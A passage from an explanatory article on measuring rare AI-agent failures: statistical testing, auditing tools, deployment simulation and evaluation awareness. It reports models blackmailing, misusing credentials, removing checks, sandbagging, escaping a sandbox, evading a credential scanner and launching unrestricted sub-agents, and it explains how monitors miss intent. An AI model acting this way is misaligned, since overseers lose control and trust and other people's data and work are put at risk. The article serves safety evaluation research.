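3. They launch 100 continuations from each of the new states. In about ten of them, the agent deletes the backup.

The estimate is (10/1,000)^3, or one in a million. It took 1,000 runs and 2,000 continuations. The same number of ordinary runs, 3,000, would have had a 0.3% chance of including even one deletion. To estimate the rate to within 20%, as in the calculation for cars, testers would need about 96 million ordinary runs but only about 86,000 runs and continuations with splitting. The 86,000 figure is optimistic because continuations from the same saved state are not fully independent. But each continuation skips the steps that the agent has already taken, so splitting saves the most computation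 on long tasks.

Splitting avoids the weakness of prepared starting states because the agent reached every saved state by itself. It also gives the correct rate of 1% in the earlier example of the wrongly set permission, where testing the two stages separately suggested 0.01%. With splitting, about ten runs out of 1,000 pass the first stage, and all their continuations pass the second because they inherit the wrong permission.

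To use splitting, testers must save and restore everything that affects what happens next. They can copy the agent's files and text history, but they can't copy a live website or make a colleague forget a message, so they need a test environment that simulates both. The environment must also vary its responses after each restart. If the tax office's server was online when the testers saved the state, and the environment repeats its old replies, no continuation will show what the agent does when the server goes down. Huo and colleagues report that current testing frameworks give developers little support for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run. The frameworks also rarely let developers introduce faults such as a service that stops responding.

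Testers also need a score that shows how close a run is to harm. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) explains that they can set the stages in advance or let the algorithm choose them as it runs, for instance by continuing only the highest-scoring tenth of runs. Both methods require the score. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies splitting to neural networks whose inputs vary at random, where testers can calculate how far each input is from breaking the requirement. For the invoice agent, testers could use the remaining disk space as the score, but they have no comparable measure of how close an agent is to misunderstanding its instructions.

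*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) calls the design of such methods critical, and the backup example shows why. Suppose the agent also deletes the backup once in 100,000 runs because it misreads an instruction while the disk is half empty. The true rate is now 11 in a million. In 99 out of 100 test campaigns, none of the first 1,000 runs will include this mistake, and the testers will report a rate of about one in a million. In the remaining campaign, one run will include it. If the testers count that run as having passed every stage, its copies will dominate the later stages and they will report about one in a thousand. The method is statistically unbiased because the average over many campaigns is correct, but a developer who runs only one will probably report one-eleventh of the true risk.

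### Making dangerous situations more common

Testers can also make the conditions that lead to harm more frequent, then reweight the results to correct for this. This is importance sampling again, but testers can choose to change the frequency of only one or two events, so the weights can vary far less than they do with old logs.

Suppose the tax office's server is offline in one real run out of 1,000, and testers take it offline in half of their 1,000 test runs. In 20 of those 500 runs, the agent releases a broken export. Since testers made the outage 500 times as common as it really is, each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The 20 failures together count as 0.04 failures in 1,000 runs, for an estimated rate of 40 per million. A thousand ordinary test runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any such failure.

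This calculation requires knowing how often the server is offline in real use. Without that figure, testers know that the agent fails in 4% of runs when the server is offline, but not how many customers will be affected. The search can also make some harmful cases rarer in testing than in real use. Each one found then gets a large weight, so a single unexpected case can change the estimate substantially.

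Researchers on self-driving cars use similar methods because waiting for dangerous situations on real roads takes too long and costs too much. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) reports that dense reinforcement learning and searches for dangerous scenarios can expose failures. A program can learn which events are most likely to cause trouble, instead of drawing them at random. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) develops such algorithms for systems that make a series of decisions, as agents do.

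Crashes alone give a learning program little information, because most simulated journeys end without one. The 2026 framework therefore also measures risk continuously during the journey. A car's speed and its distance from other vehicles are obvious inputs to such a measure. An agent that handles invoices, emails and software can do damage in many unrelated ways, so success with cars is most relevant to agents that do one narrow job with a few well-understood dangers.

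### Using AI agents as auditors

An AI auditor doesn't need a numerical score, because it can read the run so far and decide what to try next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes combining audits by AI agents with fixed tests and observation of models during training and in use. The fixed tests are usually written after the company has identified a failure. They check, for example, whether agents bypass explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

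The auditors look for failures that fixed tests and ordinary use are unlikely to reveal. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a summary of a Japanese news report, lists some of their findings. Models used another person's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were delaying their work, and made up replacement data without telling the user. Removing checks is much like editing a failing test, as the invoice agent might. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often such failures occur in real use.

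Anthropic publishes its main auditing tool, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions (Petri). A tester writes a short "seed" describing a situation or behaviour to investigate. An auditor model then fills in the details, plays the user and simulates the results of actions taken by the model being tested, and a judge model scores the record. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and branch from there, which is easy because it simulates the whole environment. The number of failures found can't be converted into a rate, because the auditor chooses branches that look promising and nobody calculates how likely they would be in real use.

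Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the new version lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately, and that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that studies one chosen behaviour in more depth.

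In August 2026, Anthropic researchers used Petri to measure whether AI agents could find ways to train ten kinds of known failure, including flattery, deception and invasion of privacy, out of other models. In one experiment, an agent worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the agent's best solution closed 65% of the gap between the early model's Petri score and a perfect one. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training process, closed 72%.

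These scores cover only the ten failures the researchers had named. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the study, describes a separate seed and scoring guide for each failure. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation, so the scores measure how bad audited conversations got, not how often ordinary ones go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so a failure it didn't recognise could have been missed in both the audit and the scoring.

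### What a clean audit is worth

If a model has a certain failure and the auditor would expose it with probability *d*, a clean audit shifts the odds in favour of the model being free of that failure by a factor of

1 / (1 − *d*),

assuming that the auditor never reports a failure that isn't there. An auditor that catches 90% of such models shifts the odds by a factor of ten, and one that catches 20% shifts them by a factor of only 1.25.

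Developers can estimate *d* by auditing models in which they have deliberately created a failure. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company openly and found that its audits could catch them. This is useful evidence about open sabotage, but *d* could be much lower for an agent that behaves well until its disk fills up thirty hours into a job.

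An audit's results also depend heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with a new framework in which the auditor works with real command-line agents that carry out their actions. Both tried to get agents to do harmful things and scored the harm and risk of the results. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Petri's audits produced a score of 13.0, which on its own could have suggested that the model was fairly safe. ANCHOR's produced 82.1. Petri's score stayed about the same when it was given ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model, and the paper attributes the remaining gap to ANCHOR's specially trained auditor and its harness. The comparison was made by ANCHOR's own developers, and it covers obedience to harmful requests, not what agents do unprompted.

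An auditor can also exaggerate the danger. Jones and colleagues point out that a search optimised to find failures may turn up some that are too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 runs out of 100. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) explains that the researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure doesn't predict ordinary behaviour. In a 2026 follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs out of 20 and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios chosen to expose failures, can't support a general safety ranking.

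Several later Claude models never attempted blackmail in the original scenario. Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced this result. Published scenarios may therefore become less informative, so auditors have to keep finding new ones.

### Audits that start from real work

An auditor that invents a whole company and its files can easily make something look artificial, and a model that notices may behave differently. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead starts from records of real coding sessions. A language model picks a suitable point to cut each session, and the auditor continues from there, writing the user's next messages and the results of the agent's actions. A judge assesses only what happens after the cut.

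The 900 audits covered every combination of 100 public sessions, three target models and three situations. In one situation, the agent has to submit code but its credential doesn't work, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to change is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.

To check realism, a judge compared 90 of the audits with other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the audit 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time in the same kind of comparison, so the continuations seemed about as realistic as the sessions they came from. Scenarios that the auditor invented from scratch won only 29% of comparisons.

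Failure rates depended far more on the situation than on the model. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of audits, while the highest failure rate in any situation was 94%. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused credentials most often, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around the file protection, and Kimi K3 most often treated questions as instructions. If a tester had tried only one of these situations, the choice of situation would have determined which model looked worst.

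These percentages apply only once the agent is in the situation. If the agent has access to a colleague's credential in one session in 1,000, a 6% rate of misuse means 60 cases per million sessions. If it has access in only one in 100,000, the same rate means fewer than one case per million. The real sessions could help testers estimate how often each situation arises, but Lim and Neo's auditor created the situations after the model had chosen a convenient place for them.

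The method gives each audit a realistic history but covers only a short continuation, at most three exchanges after the cut. Because the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, none of the three target models had written the history it continued. An agent that tends to leave misleading notes would therefore have been working from notes it had not written.

### Harms that nobody has named

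Someone has to decide what counts as harm before any of these searches can begin. Forecasting requires a behaviour whose probability testers can measure, and splitting requires a target event. AI auditors are more flexible, but HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*, an article on Petri, reports that the tool works best with specific, concrete seeds because current models aren't very good at inventing the main idea of a scenario. On an open-ended task, testers may not think of the relevant harm until they have seen it. For example, one agent destroyed an unrelated experiment to free up disk space, and few people would have written a seed for that beforehand.

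A broader definition of harm might help. Besides checking for specific failures, Lim and Neo had a judge score how far the agent went beyond what the user had asked for and how serious the consequences were. Testers can use the same two questions for any task. But the three models' average scores were all between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. The specific checks showed clear differences between the models that did not appear in these averages.

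In principle, testers could use such a general score to choose which runs to branch from, which would let them search for serious harm without specifying it in advance. This would work only if agents that slightly exceed their instructions early in a run are more likely to cause serious damage later. But the agent that deleted the experiment might have followed its instructions perfectly until the disk was full.

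## How behaviour in tests compares with behaviour in real use

Repeated runs, branching and AI audits all take place in environments that testers have built or chosen. A developer who applies the results to customers is assuming that the agent would act the same way in a similar situation at a real company. Researchers can check this assumption by measuring the same behaviour in tests and in real use. OpenAI published two such comparisons in 2026. One predicted how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT conversations, and the other compared how agents respond to warnings in a safety test and in real coding work.

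### What a test environment leaves out

Suppose testers want to know what the invoice agent does when the tax export fails. They copy the shop's code, break the export, and replace the tax office's server with a small program that accepts every file immediately. The real server is slow, sometimes goes offline, and keeps the files it received last month. In the test, the agent starts work a few minutes before the failure, whereas at the shop it might be on its third day and relying on notes from the first. The test also leaves out the shop's accountant, who is waiting for the export and might answer a question, complain, or repair the file by hand.

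These differences can make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. When the server never goes offline, mistakes like the broken export in run B stay hidden, so the agent looks safer. Leaving out the accountant makes the agent look more dangerous, because the accountant might have caught a bad export before it did any damage.

Tests with simulated tools still catch many faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses them to screen new versions of its customer service agents. A batch of 100 simulated runs took less than ten minutes, and the screening caught failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the software for reading tool calls. Read-only tools could stay connected to real data, but tools that change something returned made-up replies in the correct format. The tests therefore could not show delays, side effects, lasting changes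 or how the bank's own systems behave. Nubank also evaluates agents live and bases its deployment decisions on what happens to real customers.

The choice of situations also biases tests. OpenAI points out that developers usually build tests with a particular kind of misbehaviour in mind and favour contexts in which it has already happened.

### Regenerating real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that tries to remove most of these differences by testing new OpenAI models on conversations that users had already begun.

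1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model counts each known kind. Its share of the responses is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

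The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content (such as harassment) and misaligned actions (such as deceiving the user about tool use). The researchers registered their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

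The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. That is 12 and 7 of the same 13 cases, each a kind of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The "standard tests" were Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

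With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to almost 100%. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of these were about extremism. The Challenging Prompts recorded no extremism failures for any model, so they showed no change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. The study counted each "no change" result as a wrong prediction. In the other two cases, both about violent wrongdoing, the prompts predicted the wrong direction of change.

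When the 14 comparable cases with smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation was also right 84% of the time across all tracked kinds of misbehaviour, including misaligned actions, that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Predicting the actual frequency is harder. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and their correlation with those rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. Any method that can separate the common kinds from the rare ones will produce a high correlation.

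Assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model is a tougher baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and a preregistered statistical test found no overall advantage. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but in only 3 of the other 9, and before release a developer doesn't know which rates will change.

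The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' audit found it in a simulation of that release, so the method can reveal at least some problems that nobody has thought to look for. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

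To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. The model and requests were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. It accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected it. If they are right, this mismatch, which was unrelated to the users' requests, hid about 95% of the calculator hacking.

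In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour in real use varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusted its system prompts and other settings during that time. A forecast based on last month's conversations can therefore be wrong even if the simulation is perfect.

Rare failures are still hard to detect, since a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss one that occurs once in 10 million. Even the audit of roughly 700,000 real responses after GPT-5.4's release was designed to find only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more than about once in 35,000 responses.

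### One response and a whole run

Each ChatGPT forecast covers a single response, and everything before it comes from a conversation between a user and the old model. Using the earlier notation, where *p*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs and *q*(*s*) is the probability of misbehaviour there, the simulation estimates

Σ *p*old(*s*) × *q*new(*s*),

while the rate that users will encounter is

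Σ *p*new(*s*) × *q*new(*s*).

Suppose the old version of the invoice agent broke the tax export in 1% of runs, and the new version, which makes bolder changes, breaks it in 5%. If the new version tampers with the failing test in 10% of the runs where the export breaks, a simulation based on the old version's logs will forecast tampering in 0.1% of runs, but the real rate will be 0.5%. The forecast is too low because the old version broke the export less often. Using old logs to evaluate whole runs has the same weakness, but regenerating only one response avoids the wildly varying weights that make whole-run evaluation so hard.

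For chats, this part of the error was fairly small, as the factor of 2.5 shows. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But in a chat, the user writes every other message and largely decides where the conversation goes, whereas in a long agent run, the agent's own actions produce most of the history. A single regenerated response can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake ten steps later, or how the user would have reacted.

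A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back to the user. Many of those calls depend on the state of files, databases and services when the call was made, and testers can rarely reconstruct all of it. Connecting the new agent to the real systems instead could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 as the agent, and the model imitating the tools had several aids:

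- the record of the original run, so that it could repeat a reply when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands and return the real output
- a searchable database of past tool calls and replies
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

As a check on the result, another model was given the real continuation of a run and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the error rate was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

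A simulated tool reply can look real and still be wrong. If the invoice agent runs the shop's tests, "all tests passed" is a plausible reply even if the real tax export would have failed. The copy of the code prevents this for commands that need only the code. For a call to the tax office's server, the model has to invent a reply or rely on old records, which help less once the new agent takes steps that aren't in them.

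Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so they wanted the simulation to reproduce the outages and connection problems in the original runs. A simulator that never returned errors would probably make agents look safer than they are.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This is better evidence than the comparison of continuations because it concerns the agent's behaviour. But repeating its own runs is also the easiest case, since the model is likely to make many of the same calls and get the recorded replies. Switching to a different model is a harder test of the method, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence that it would still work after a sudden expansion in what models can do.

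### Agents that did worse in the test

The other comparison, in Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), looked at agents on long tasks. The paper compared results from a safety test, in which agents encounter a warning during their work and should respect it, with similar moments in anonymised records of real Codex use. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

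OpenAI called the result "somewhat surprising" because most people who worry about gaps between tests and real use expect the opposite. A model that knows it is in a safety test can behave well to look good, so researchers feared that tests would make models seem safer than they are.

The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. But many models misunderstood what the test was for. Some took it for a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an agent. An agent that suspects such an attack has a reason to ignore a warning in a file, because the warning might be part of the attack.

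Infobae gives the success rates for these groups:

| What the agent thought the test was about | Respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting prompt injection (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

These figures alone don't show that the wrong guess caused the failures. An agent that had already decided to ignore the warning might have used prompt injection as a justification. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. An agent's beliefs about what testers want can therefore change its behaviour.

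It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps, but there were only six models, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. If the warnings in the test were more ambiguous, or obeying them made the task harder to finish, agents would have done worse in the test even without realising they were being tested. The experiment with different instructions doesn't rule this out, because it was run only within the test.

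A test that makes agents look worse than they are is harmless only if the developer knows how large the gap is between test results and real use. Suppose a new model respects warnings in 50% of test cases. If its gap is 10.2 points, it will ignore about 40% of warnings in real use. If the gap is 37.4 points, it will ignore about 13%. The same test score can therefore go with failure rates that differ by a factor of three. The next model's gap might also fall outside this range, or the test might make that model look better than it is.

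Unequal gaps can also reverse a comparison between models. A model that scores 50% with a gap of 10 points does worse in practice than one that scores 45% with a gap of 35 points. This doesn't seem to have generally happened here, as OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore somewhat useful for choosing between them.

The scores are harder to interpret when developers use them to measure progress. If a new model is better at guessing what the test is about, its score could rise from close to 22.8% towards 61.3% without any change in how it treats warnings in real use. This would look to the developer like a large improvement in safety. Training a model on the test could raise its score in the same way, by teaching it to recognise this kind of test.

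### How well models recognise tests

AI models can distinguish tests from real use more reliably in records of agents' work than in ordinary chats. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which nine models classified 1,000 records from 61 datasets as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work. The best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77 on chats. Some models could also identify a test's purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 84% of the time on multiple-choice questions, without any hint that the record came from a test.

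Needham and colleagues' models guessed "test" too often, and the question itself may have made them suspicious. Real users don't ask an agent whether it is in a test, so it's also useful to look at what models say without being asked. Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, judged the record to be a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
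| The model reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model stated that it was in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Many of the clues in traditional tests were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

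The table also shows that estimates of test awareness are uncertain. GPT-5.2 could recognise practically every test when asked, but it stated that it was in an alignment test in at most 26.8% of cases. The true rate could be anywhere in between, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and researchers who rely on written reasoning will miss those cases.

Models' awareness of being tested makes some good results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information. In tests, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The company warned that an increase in test awareness might have influenced these results. If it did, the rate may have fallen less in real use than in the tests, where it fell roughly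 thirtyfold.

Models can become aware of being tested without developers teaching them about tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examine metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task as presented. They report that it increased in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning intended only to improve capabilities. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. One plausible reason is that training rewards whatever earns a high grade, and thinking about how the grader works can help a model earn one.

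OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind. That is a judgment about the trend, and the gap Hsu and Arnesen found shows that awareness can also lower a score.

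Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic is also concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model might do this to hide a dangerous capability and improve its chances of release, and even capability tests would then underestimate what it can do.

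Longer test runs give a model more chances to detect that it is being tested. If each simulated tool reply has a 0.5% chance of giving the test away, a run with 20 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no giveaway, but a run with 500 replies has only about an 8% chance. The replies must also be consistent with each other, so a file that an agent creates in the morning must still be there in the afternoon, with the right date and contents. A longer test therefore covers more of the situations that arise late in a run, but it is harder to keep realistic.

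Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. In up to 23.5% of the real Codex cases, the agent's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. An agent that mistakes a customer's computer for a test environment could run a dangerous command, believing it will have no real effect. Testers who focus on whether agents notice tests will miss this mistake, because it only happens in real use.

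### What realism costs

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Business Standard reports that the company doesn't consider this sufficient and intends to keep safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests. Newer models may recognise a scenario as artificial even if earlier ones didn't, according to OpenAI, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests.

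The most realistic test would let the agent use real internet services and contact real people. It could also harm people who haven't agreed to take part, for example if the agent sent a false invoice to a customer or changed software that strangers rely on. Read-only access protects them by blocking the agent's emails and changes. Testers may then see that the agent tried to contact someone, but not how that person would have replied or what the agent would have done next.

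Privacy also limits which real work developers can use. In their main study, Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions would cover much of the work that companies give to agents, such as handling an online shop's invoices. Their separate study of Codex used only employees' runs for which they had a complete copy of the code. An agent that works across a company's email, accounts and customer database may behave quite differently.

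Outside researchers have even less data. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated 100,000 responses with each of three newer models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is accurate enough to give an outsider a rough idea of a chat model's failures. The researchers did not test the method on agents, whose records contain files and tool replies as well as conversation.

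Hsu and Arnesen's approach is also limited, because the gap between testing and real use can only be measured once a model is in use. OpenAI has started to track this gap, which should show whether its tests are becoming more or less representative. For a model that has only been used in tests, the developer has to estimate the gap from an earlier model, but the largest gap among the six models in the study was more than three times the smallest.

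## What limited deployment and real use have revealed

Some failures appear only when people give an agent real work. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added safeguards before restoring limited access.

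### A public submission and some private solutions

In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to adjust the size of each training step. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit code publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, was restricted to prevent this, but after an hour the model found a weakness and submitted the code.

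OpenAI says earlier models had given up at the same point. Tests with those models would have made the sandbox look secure only because none of them had tried hard enough to get out. When a restriction holds in testing, that is evidence only that it will hold for agents about as persistent as the ones tested.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 produced when the company Prime Intellect tested Claude on the same contest. This leak mostly helped other people train a small model faster, but if it had exposed a customer's private data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

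The speedrun that revealed this failure was an internal evaluation of research skill, and the model broke out of its sandbox while doing well on it. Developers can find safety failures in capability tests if they read the records as well as the scores.

In another case, the model had to solve a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then found a way to use the credential without triggering the scanner. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner, but the scanner checked only for credentials, so it did not detect this intent.

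### When every step looks acceptable

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These controls can fail even without a technical weakness. Suppose the online shop lets the invoice agent see the total wage bill but not anyone's individual pay. The agent looks up the total for May and then the total for June, when one employee joined and nothing else changed. The rules allow both look-ups, but the difference between the totals is the new employee's salary.

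The shop could ban the agent from seeing totals, but the agent may need them for its work. An agent preparing an annual report, for example, would have a good reason to make the same two look-ups. To tell the two cases apart, a monitor has to consider the task, the user's instructions and what the agent does with the numbers.

OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

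When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a real attempt to get around a restriction, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also stops 1% of harmless sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it will correctly stop 90 and wrongly stop about 1,000. Users who learn that eleven out of twelve alerts are false may start clicking "continue" without looking. A developer who measures only how many failures the monitor detects will not notice the false alarms or their effect on users.

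### Turning failures into tests

An incident-derived evaluation is a test built from a failure observed in real use. To build one from the speedrun case, a developer could give an agent a task whose background documents contradict the user's instructions about where to send the results. The developer would then block the forbidden route and leave the agent to work for several hours.

A test built from a real incident has an advantage over an invented scenario because the situation has occurred at least once. But a model trained on it may learn to behave well only in that situation. OpenAI reports that improvements on its incident-derived tests also led to safer behaviour in production. This is the right check, but OpenAI gives no figures. A stricter check would be to train the model on material from half of the known incidents and see whether it also improves on the other half.

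The investigation also found that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When the company trained the long-running model to remember them better, it stayed aligned for longer. This is one reason the risk at step 800 can differ from the risk at step 8. Short tests can hardly detect this weakness. In a ten-step test, the user's instructions are still near the end of the text the model reads, so the model has had little chance to lose track of them. OpenAI doesn't report how quickly its models forgot, so testers can't infer how long a test must be to reveal the problem.

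OpenAI tested its safeguards by recreating a few of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved and letting the model work in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

- The model started a second agent with the usual restrictions switched off, although the task didn't require this.
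- When a resource it had been using disappeared, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to reach some belonging to other employees.
- On a machine that had stopped responding properly, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it could run.

The last of these was harmless only because the command failed. If it had succeeded, it might have destroyed hours of someone's work. A developer that rates failures by the damage they did will therefore underestimate how serious some of them are.

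OpenAI cautions that a replay doesn't always lead to the same misaligned action, because the model's behavior is partly random and the company can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. If the model behaves well the second time, the replay doesn't test the safeguards. Suppose a developer replays 20 failures and the model repeats 10 of them. Even if the safeguards catch all 10, the share they miss could still be as high as 26% (95% upper bound). Replaying each failure many times, with and without the safeguards, would give a better estimate and show how often the failure recurs when the safeguards are off.

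In its July post, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. It didn't report how many runs this covered or how long they lasted, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from this record.

### Agents that influenced one another

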